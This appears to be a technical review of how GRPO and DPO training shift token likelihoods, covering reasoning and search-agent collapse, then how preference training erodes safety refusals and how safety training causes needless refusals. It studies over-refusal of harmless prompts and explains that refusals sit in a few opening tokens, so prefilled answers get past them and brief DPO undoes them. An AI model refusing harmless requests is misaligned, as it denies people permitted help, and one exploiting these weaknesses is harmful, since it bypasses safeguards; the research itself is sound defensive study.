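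In one question about odd primes below 30, the wrong rollout left out 29 and counted eight instead of nine. The high-scoring tokens included "odd", "prime" and "intersection", which were part of correct reasoning. In the one-update test, removing the penalty from high-scoring tokens made the correct rollouts more likely on every question. Removing it from the same number of random tokens helped much less.

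The theorem behind NTHR assumes that all rollouts differ in their first token, so it doesn't cover shared prefixes, but NTHR still affects them. A shared-prefix token tends to score high because the sum compares it with its own copies in the correct rollouts. In the pens group, dropping the penalty on "Start with the boxes." would change its net coefficient from 0 to +4. Like GAW-PO, NTHR can therefore push up the probability of openings that plain training leaves alone.

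The table shows average accuracy on the five tests. All but the fourth row used problems from MATH for training.

| Model | Before training (%) | GRPO (%) | GRPO with NTHR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 9.5 | 11.7 | 12.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 23.1 | 27.0 | 28.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 19.1 | 41.1 | 41.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, harder problems | 19.1 | 37.8 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.4 | 33.9 | 36.3 |

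All the averages improve, but they depend heavily on two small tests. The 3B model solved five more of the 40 AMC problems and one more of the 30 AIME problems, but its combined score on the other three tests fell. On the 500 MATH problems, NTHR beat GRPO in three rows and lost in two. The evidence that NTHR raises the likelihood of correct rollouts is much stronger than the evidence that it makes the model better at mathematics.

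Reducing the penalty on every token of the wrong rollouts gave Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B an average of 40.0%, below both GRPO and NTHR. This suggests that the choice of tokens matters, but three AMC problems and one AIME problem account for the whole gap to NTHR. NTHR needs no extra rollouts and took about 4% of the training time.

### Collapse in search agents

The problem can be more severe when models use tools. Search-R1 trains search agents that write a query, read the retrieved documents, and then search again or answer. This training often collapses with GRPO. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports collapse within 300 steps in all four Qwen2.5 models tested.

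The likelihood of correct rollouts hardly changed at first, although the reward was rising. From about step 60 to step 120, the likelihood fell slowly while the reward continued to rise. After that, the likelihood dropped sharply, the gradients grew and the reward collapsed. Deng and colleagues describe a self-reinforcing process in which less likely rollouts produce larger gradients, which then lower the likelihood further. When they repeated the one-update test with models from steps 120 to 140, the correct rollouts became less likely on more than half of the questions.

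By step 140, about 60% of the wrong rollouts began with a search that retrieved the same documents as the first search in a correct rollout. If both rollouts wrote exactly the same query, their shared prefix would also include the documents, and GRPO would average the signals as in the pens example. If they worded the query differently, penalizing the wrong rollout's wording could also lower the probability of the correct rollout's wording. Either case could produce matching documents, so the 60% figure can't distinguish them.

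To prevent the collapse, Deng and colleagues added a penalty called LLDS for rollouts with an advantage of zero or more. For each query or answer the model writes, it is

$$\sum_k \max\big(0,\ \log \pi_{\text{old}}(y_k) - \log \pi_\theta(y_k)\big)$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model that wrote the rollouts. The penalty applies only if the total log-probability of that query or answer has fallen, and it affects only the tokens that fell. It is zero until the model has moved away from $\pi_{\text{old}}$, so it starts to act after the first update on a batch. A variant called LLDS-MA protects the final answer less, which encourages the model to keep searching.

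The scores below are the average share of exactly correct answers on seven question-answering tests.

| Model | GRPO (%) | With LLDS (%) | With LLDS-MA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.2 | 36.0 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 33.6 | 44.1 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.0 | 48.0 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 39.6 | 48.3 | – |

The GRPO scores come from the original Search-R1 experiments and use the best model before the collapse, so the gains aren't simply the difference between a working model and a broken one. With a penalty weight of 0.01, the collapse came at about step 220 instead of 200, and with 0.2 it didn't occur. LLDS requires no extra rollouts.

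These results show that preventing drops in likelihood keeps training stable. They are weaker evidence that such drops start the collapse, because a penalty for moving away from a recent version of the model could also prevent a collapse that had another cause.

### Dropping rollouts or reducing their penalties

Other methods try to protect correct steps without changing how the model samples its rollouts. DaGRPO drops correct and wrong rollouts that are too close in quality. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (He, Wu and Wang, 2026) lowers the credit of tokens whose probability changes when the model reads a verdict on its answer. *TTPO* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) masks the tokens most likely to be correct in wrong rollouts. The table gives averages over different sets of mathematics tests, so only the two scores within a row are comparable.

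| Method | Model | Without it (%) | With it (%) | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DaGRPO, dropping only | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 44.1 | 45.9 | GPT-4o scores every rollout |
| Verdict-based credit | Qwen3-1.7B | 49.0 | 53.7 | the model re-scores each rollout twice |
| Verdict-based credit | Qwen3-4B | 71.2 | 73.3 | the model re-scores each rollout twice |
| TTPO's mask | Qwen3-1.7B | 41.6 | 44.3 | none |

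In DaGRPO, GPT-4o rates each rollout from 1 to 10. The method keeps a correct rollout only if its rating is at least three points above that of the highest-rated wrong one, and a wrong rollout only if its rating is at least three points below that of the lowest-rated correct one. The full method also trains on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, which raised the average to 48.8%. More than half of the claimed 4.7-point gain therefore comes from those solutions.

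The rule can drop every correct rollout in a group. Suppose four correct rollouts score 9 and four wrong ones score 7, 3, 3 and 3. The wrong rollout with a 7 is too close to the correct ones, so the rule drops all five. Only three wrong rollouts remain, and an opening common to the whole group now has a net coefficient of −3 instead of zero. GPT-4o's scores also measure quality rather than wording, so two solutions that differ in one number could receive very different scores and both stay in.

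He and colleagues call their signal counterfactual because it measures how each token's log-probability changes depending on whether they tell the model that the solution is excellent and correct or terrible and wrong.

Among tokens whose probability changed noticeably under both verdicts, 91–96% moved in the same direction both times, although good tokens might be expected to become more likely under the first verdict and less likely under the second. The biggest changes were in words such as "Wait", "But" and "Therefore", while numbers and mathematical symbols hardly changed. When tokens were rewarded or penalised according to the direction of the change, training collapsed within about 30 updates.

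Their method, CSCR, therefore uses only the size of the change. If $s$ is the larger of the two changes and is at least 0.05, the token's weight is

$$w = 1 - 0.2\,\big(1 - e^{-10(s - 0.05)}\big)$$

and otherwise it is one. The method then rescales the weights so that they average one within each rollout. This is a mild adjustment. In the initial measurements, at least 82% of tokens stayed below the threshold under both verdicts, so rescaling would raise their weight by at most about 4%, and no other token would lose more than 20%.

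A gain of 4.7 points from such small changes is surprising, and its cause is unclear. Raising the weights of sensitive tokens by up to 20% also improved on GRPO, though by less. Lowering them by up to 50% or 100% made training collapse. These results support small adjustments, but they don't show that sensitive tokens should get less credit.

TTPO particularly needs a mask. It trains without known answers, treating the most common answer among 64 rollouts as correct. It applies GRPO penalties to rollouts that disagree with that answer, but trains differently on those that agree. Wang and colleagues point out that TTPO lacks the upward pushes that, in ordinary GRPO, offset penalties on correct tokens in wrong rollouts.

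The mask gives each token the score $-\log p\,(1 - \hat H)$, where $p$ is the token's probability and $\hat H$ is the model's uncertainty at that position on a scale from 0 to 1. It keeps the penalty only on the half of the tokens with the higher scores. In the pens solution, a 12 with a probability of 0.99 scores at most 0.01, while a 16 with a probability of 0.02 can score up to 3.9. The mask would remove the penalty from the multiplication and keep it on the faulty sum. But if the model gave a high probability to 16 as the sum of 12 and 2, the mask would remove the penalty from that mistake too.

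Removing the mask lowered accuracy on all three tests, from 46.5% to 45.4% on AIME 2026, from 31.6% to 29.5% on HMMT 2026, and from 54.7% to 50.0% on BRUMO 2025. The mask uses the same 64 rollouts as the majority vote, so it requires no additional sampling.

### Restarting from a shared prefix

*Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) introduces a more direct approach, Self-Reset Policy Optimization (SRPO), which creates the overlap on purpose. The model solves a problem in numbered steps until it produces a wrong solution. It then names the first wrong step and writes four new continuations from just before it. In the wrong pens solution, it would restart after "3 × 4 = 12,". GRPO then compares these four continuations with one another, alongside a second group of four ordinary rollouts.

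For a simpler algorithm, Samanta and colleagues prove that restarting only from states with a clearly better next step reduces the required samples by a factor of $1/p^2$ compared with random restarts, where $p$ is the probability that the model reaches such a state. With $p = 0.1$, it needs 100 times fewer samples. The proof assumes that these states can be recognised perfectly, but SRPO has to rely on the model's own judgement.

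SRPO masks the shared prefix in the group of continuations. With equal token weights, this prefix would get no net update even without the mask. But the loss averages over each rollout's tokens, and the mask removes the prefix from that average. If the prefix has 300 of a rollout's 400 tokens, each remaining token counts four times as much. This reweighting probably explains part of the stronger signal per token that Samanta and colleagues report in the continuations than in ordinary rollouts.

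They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 400 olympiad problems and tested it on ten sets of questions. These are five of the results, with standard deviations over three runs.

| Test | Before training (%) | GRPO (%) | Random restarts (%) | SRPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad problems | 26.0 | 25.0 ± 1.5 | 25.7 ± 0.9 | 25.5 ± 1.2 |
| StrategyQA | 71.4 | 69.5 ± 2.8 | 69.6 ± 3.9 | 74.9 ± 0.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 65.8 | 66.1 ± 16.7 | 77.7 ± 2.3 | 80.6 ± 0.9 |
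| Materials science | 30.0 | 29.4 ± 5.7 | 37.5 ± 2.9 | 39.3 ± 2.6 |
| Physics | 26.6 | 26.9 ± 6.8 | 39.8 ± 13.0 | 45.5 ± 11.8 |

SRPO had the best score on seven of the ten tests for Qwen and on six for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. But it didn't improve Qwen's results on olympiad problems, the kind Qwen was trained on. Random restarts achieved most of SRPO's gain for Qwen on the last three tests, although Samanta and colleagues describe them as comparable to GRPO. For OLMo, random restarts scored well below GRPO on materials science and physics, so the value of finding the error seems to vary between models.

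The restart point did matter in a programming experiment with OLMo. According to Claude Opus 4.5, about half of the restarts came at or before the first real error. At least one of four continuations was correct for 28.7% of these error-free prefixes, compared with 16.3% of prefixes that already contained the error.

Of these methods, only SRPO needs a different kind of sampling. Samanta and colleagues kept the training budget at roughly eight rollouts per problem by replacing four ordinary rollouts with four continuations. The model must also write the failed solution, which doesn't count towards the eight, and an answer that identifies that solution's first wrong step.

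## What happens when a model is trained to refuse?

Preference training can make a model refuse fewer harmful requests, even when the labels never favour a harmful answer over a refusal. This is most likely when the two answers in a pair differ only in wording, so that the label has little to do with refusing.

### Pairs that teach refusal and pairs that don't

Suppose the preferred answer to a harmful request is "I can't help with that." and the rejected answer is "I can help with that." If each word is one token, the shared prefix is just "I", and the next token largely determines whether the model refuses. DPO raises the probability of "can't" at that position and lowers the probability of "can".

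Suppose the preferred answer is "I can't help with that" and the rejected answer is "I can't assist with that." The shared prefix "I can't" cancels, so DPO trains the model to prefer "help" to "assist". The label may reflect a small difference in tone, or nothing at all. The pair gives no direct signal on "I can't", the words that make the answer a refusal.

Such pairs are common because models word their refusals in similar ways. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) reports that the most frequent opening accounts for over 20% of answers to harmful instructions, but only about 1% of answers to ordinary ones.

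### The SORRY-Bench experiment

Razin and colleagues showed that training on such pairs can go very badly. They used pairs of answers that Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct had written to SORRY-Bench prompts. In more than 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals. A judge model classified each answer, and they always preferred a refusal to a non-refusal. When both answers were of the same type, a reward model chose between them. They trained on about 370 of the 435 prompts.

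After one pass of DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. The drops on held-out prompts were similar. The pass took only about 12 updates of 32 pairs each. Choosing at random between answers of the same type gave similar results, so the reward model's preferences didn't cause the drop.

One Llama prompt asked for an email to recruit retired women into a pyramid scheme. The preferred answer began "I cannot write", the rejected one began "I can't help", and both ended with the same offer of other help. After DPO, the model wrote the email. The answers first differ in how they refuse, so the pair resembles the No and Never test, in which training often made Yes more likely. In one Gemma pair, both refusals began "I cannot provide", so the words that made them refusals cancelled out in the DPO loss.

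The preferred refusals became much less likely, but Razin and colleagues report only totals for whole answers. If only the later wording had lost probability, the models would have kept refusing, just with different wording. The fall in refusal rates therefore suggests that the openings lost probability too. Where both answers in a pair open identically, that loss must come from updates for later tokens, which also change shared parameters, or from other pairs. Confirming this would require recording the change in probability at each token.

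Razin and colleagues also trained separately on the pairs with two refusals and on the pairs with two non-refusals. In both cases the preferred answers became less likely and refusal rates dropped as they had on the full dataset, so near-identical refusals weren't the only cause. The drop in refusals is less surprising for the non-refusal pairs, since every preferred answer in them complies with a harmful request.

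### Three remedies

Razin and colleagues tried three ways to prevent the damage. The table shows the average change in the preferred answers' log-probability, with standard deviations over three runs.

| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 ± 5.3 | −48.1 ± 22.1 |
| DPO with fine-tuning term | +20.2 ± 2.4 | +28.6 ± 0.3 |
| DPO on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores | −45.7 ± 2.5 | −27.7 ± 2.7 |
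| DPO on human-labelled answers from varied models | +54.6 ± 3.2 | +24.9 ± 3.0 |

All three remedies prevented the fall in refusals. Filtering worked better than the fine-tuning term, even though the researchers had tuned that term's strength for the highest refusal rate. The preferred answers still lost much of their probability after filtering, but it presumably went to other refusals, which would make the displacement harmless. A falling log-probability is therefore, on its own, a poor warning sign that the model will refuse less.

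The filtered set contained only about 18 pairs, less than one batch of 32, so a single pass would be one update. Training less may explain some of the protection, but it wouldn't explain a rise in refusals. Pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal also tended to have lower scores than pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals. Keeping all the mixed pairs, which requires no score, might therefore work about as well as filtering by score.

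Training on the human-labelled data differed from training on the original pairs in several ways. Each human-labelled pair contained a refusal and a non-refusal, the answers came from other models, and the learning rate was one-fifth as high. The experiment doesn't show which of these differences mattered.

*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) also reports that the likelihood of preferred answers hardly fell under a DPO loss with a fine-tuning term. But it didn't test the loss without that term, so it adds little evidence that the term prevented a larger drop.

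### Later tests

Both models date from 2024, and nobody appears to have published a direct replication on newer ones. The closest later test, *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), complicates the case for using answers from varied models. The researchers trained six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with DPO on 10,000 safety prompts and compared sources of answers. The safest models learned from their own answers, with a reward model picking the best and worst of several. Pairing a preferred answer from GPT-4o or another stronger model with the trained model's own rejected answer gave some of the worst results.

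With the GPT-4o pairs, the training loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps, and a linear classifier could easily separate preferred from rejected answers. The model could therefore lower the loss by learning GPT-4o's style, without learning much about safety.

These findings are compatible with the SORRY-Bench experiment. The best and worst of several answers should differ more than two random samples do, and models that had just finished supervised fine-tuning probably produced fewer pairs in which both answers were refusals. In Razin and colleagues' human-labelled data, both the preferred and the rejected answers came from many models, so style was a poor predictor of the label. However, Wang and colleagues also drew both answers from pools of 6 or 11 models, and this was also less safe than using the model's own answers. The variety of sources therefore probably isn't why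 the human-labelled data worked.

DPO can also increase refusals, though sometimes only modestly. *MCP Safety Training* (2025) describes training models on 4,410 pairs to refuse attacks disguised as harmless requests to use software tools. The best resulting model, Llama-3.1-8B, refused only a third of the attacks by the strictest measure.

### Why the first few tokens matter so much

A model's first few words usually determine whether it refuses. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 330 harmful instructions, and 96.1% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They then supplied the opening words of each answer to base models, which have had no safety training. The table shows how often the completed answers were harmful.

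| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base (%) | Gemma-7B base (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 85.4 |
| "I apologize" | 14.4 | 14.1 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 1.0 |

The base models had already learned from ordinary text to continue a refusal once it had begun, so safety training can succeed by making a few opening tokens more likely and changing little else. Qi and colleagues compared safety-trained models with their base versions on harmful answers and found that the predictions differed most at the first few tokens. When robustness tests got an answer past its usual opening, the trained models often went on to produce harmful content.

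This helps explain how 12 updates could do so much harm. If all prompts behaved alike, a fall of 0.8 in the log-probability of refusing would lower a refusal rate of 74.4% to 33.4%. The log-probability of Llama's preferred refusals fell by about 48 on average, so less than 2% of that loss would be enough to cause this drop if it fell on the opening words.

Ordinary training does little to teach a model to refuse partway through an answer. People who write example answers rarely start with harmful text and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that nearly always opens with a refusal rarely samples a harmful opening, so it is rarely penalized for continuing one. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) gives a theorem in which the training gradient stays concentrated on early positions and predictions at later positions remain close to the base model's. This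 fits the softmax gradient, which is small when the target token is already likely, as the rest of a refusal is after "I cannot".

The models seem to keep detecting harm as an answer goes on. According to *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), inserting the tokens that normally open an assistant's message reveals a clear internal signal of harmfulness even deep into an answer, but the model doesn't reliably act on that signal.

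*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) uses staged training to try to suppress later tokens in unsafe answers. At positions 20 to 100, its measure of suppression, averaged over three models, rose from 3.3 with standard DPO to 9.0 with the curriculum. Suppression over the whole answer rose slightly more, about threefold, so the curriculum strengthened suppression throughout without shifting it towards later tokens.

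### Giving extra weight to the words of a refusal

*Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) uses separate loss terms to teach refusals and suppress harmful answers. The first term of its method, DOOR, fine-tunes the model on refusals that follow part of a harmful answer, so it learns to stop partway. The second lowers the probability of harmful answers and weakens as they become less likely. The push toward the refusal never weakens, whereas in DPO the pushes toward the refusal and away from the harmful answer both weaken as the margin between the two answers grows.

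A second version, W-DOOR, multiplies the loss on each refusal token by

$$\omega_t = \left(\frac{p^{\text{safe}}_t}{p^{\text{ref}}_t}\right)^{1/\tau}$$

Here $p^{\text{safe}}_t$ is the token's probability under a model already trained for safety, for example with DPO, and $p^{\text{ref}}_t$ is its probability under the reference model. The log of their ratio is the token's implicit reward, up to the factor $\beta$. With $\tau = 5$, the paper's setting, a token that is ten times as likely under the safety-trained model gets a weight of only 1.58. Words such as "cannot" tended to get higher weights when the refusal followed part of a harmful answer. Otherwise, the meaningful words mostly did not get high weights.

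The table gives results for Llama-3-8B. The first two columns show how often the model produced harmful content in two kinds of robustness test. The last column shows how often it refused prompts from XSTest, which uses harmless prompts with risky-sounding language to check for needless refusals (*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff*, 2026).

| Method | Answer already begun (%) | Several turns (%) | Needless refusals (%) |
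|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.7 | 52.1 | 40.9 |
| Fine-tuning on refusals after partial harmful answers | 7.1 | 51.1 | 39.6 |
| DPO | 21.0 | 52.1 | 45.6 |
| DOOR | 5.5 | 48.9 | 40.7 |
| W-DOOR | 3.4 | 44.7 | 44.0 |

Most of the improvement in the first column came from showing the model how to refuse partway through an answer. Token weights reduced harmful content a little further, and they helped more in multi-turn conversations, especially for Gemma-2-2B, where the rate fell from 52.5% to 34.7%. But needless refusals rose from 40.7% to 44.0% in both models. Zhao and colleagues suggest the cause may be too much emphasis on switching to a refusal, possibly because some of the supplied beginnings were harmless. Needless refusals did fall over the ten passes of training, so longer training may reverse some of the increase.

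These experiments also show that a clear contrast doesn't always prevent likelihood displacement. Each pair contrasted a safe answer with a harmful one, yet after a harmful beginning, the DPO model assigned lower probability to the safe answer's tokens than the original model did.

### Do shared words in prompts cause needless refusals?

Training a model to refuse a harmful prompt may also lead it to refuse a harmless one with similar wording, because the two prompts can produce similar hidden states. This can happen even though DPO doesn't train the model to predict the prompt's tokens. Overlap between prompts therefore has a different effect from overlap between the two answers in a pair, which follow the same prompt.

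Let $r$ and $h$ be a refusal and a compliant answer to a harmful prompt $x$, and let $r'$ and $h'$ be the same for a harmless prompt $x'$. After a small DPO step that prefers $r$ to $h$, the log-odds of refusing the harmless prompt change by approximately

$$\eta\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\left\langle \nabla_\theta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(r' \mid x')}{\pi_\theta(h' \mid x')},\ \nabla_\theta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(r \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(h \mid x)} \right\rangle$$

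A positive inner product makes a needless refusal more likely, through the same kind of spillover that changes the probability of a shared prefix. If both answers in the training pair are refusals, the second gradient reflects a difference in wording, and there is no general reason to expect more needless refusals.

The closest measurement of this spillover comes from supervised fine-tuning. In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) found that the gradients from harmful prompts resembled the gradients for refusing harmless look-alikes more than those for answering them. They then removed the main refusal directions from the updates on harmless look-alikes. With this change, Gemma-7B answered 89.8% of harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 80.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. This tests the spillover only indirectly, because the method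 doesn't change the updates from harmful prompts, which are the supposed cause.

In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) removed the harmful intent from training prompts, kept the rest, and reworded these harmless prompts at three increasing distances from the original. After fine-tuning, a Llama-3 model refused 71.4% of the harmless prompts that hadn't been reworded, but 45.4% of the most distant versions. Before fine-tuning, it had refused less than 4% of either. The most distant versions also left out details, so wording wasn't the only difference.

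Harmless examples with matching wording reduced the problem. With 248 of these in the training data, the model refused 59.2% of the hard prompts in OR-Bench, another test of needless refusals, compared with 99.9% when the harmless data consisted of about 22,000 general instructions. However, harmful answers on SORRY-Bench rose from 1.4% to 8.0%. Xue and colleagues saw the same pattern with reinforcement learning.

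The wording of the refusal matters as well as the wording of the prompt. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned base models on the same harmful requests with differently arranged refusals. The table shows the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the models answered after fine-tuning.

| Refusals in the training data | Llama-3.1-8B (%) | Mistral-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal sentence first, then an explanation | 39 | 49 |
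| Refusal sentence in the middle | 58 | 57 |
| Refusal sentence last | 60 | 60 |
| Explanation only | 71 | 75 |

None of these models complied with more than 6% of direct harmful requests. A fixed opening seems to cause many of the needless refusals, regardless of its meaning. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before every explanation, Llama answered only 44% of the harmless prompts. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) also reports fewer needless refusals after training models to reflect on safety before they refuse.

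An opening can cause a refusal even without safety training. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that supplying the words "I'm sorry" makes a base model refuse safe requests as well as unsafe ones, including a request about stopping a Python process.

Kim and Kim came closest to isolating the role of shared words. They made five versions of the training data, one for each of five risky keywords, including "shoot" and "steal". In each version, they added the opening refusal sentence only to answers whose prompts contained that version's keyword. Each model then answered fewer harmless prompts containing its own keyword than the other four models did on average, with drops ranging from 6 points for "money" to about 17 for "shoot". With 50 prompts per keyword, any one of these drops could be noise, but all five went in the same direction.

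None of these experiments isolates the mechanism in preference training. Zhao and colleagues' DPO model refused more XSTest prompts than the original, but they didn't vary how much wording the harmless and harmful prompts shared. A direct test would use the same harmful prompts in two DPO runs, one on refusals paired with compliant answers and one on pairs of refusals. It would then measure how often each model refuses harmless versions of those prompts, with wording changed by different amounts. The formula above suggests that training on refusals paired with compliant answers would increase needless refusals, especially of the harmless prompts worded most like the harmful ones. The SORRY-Bench results suggest that training on pairs of refusals would make the model refuse less, even when the request is harmful.
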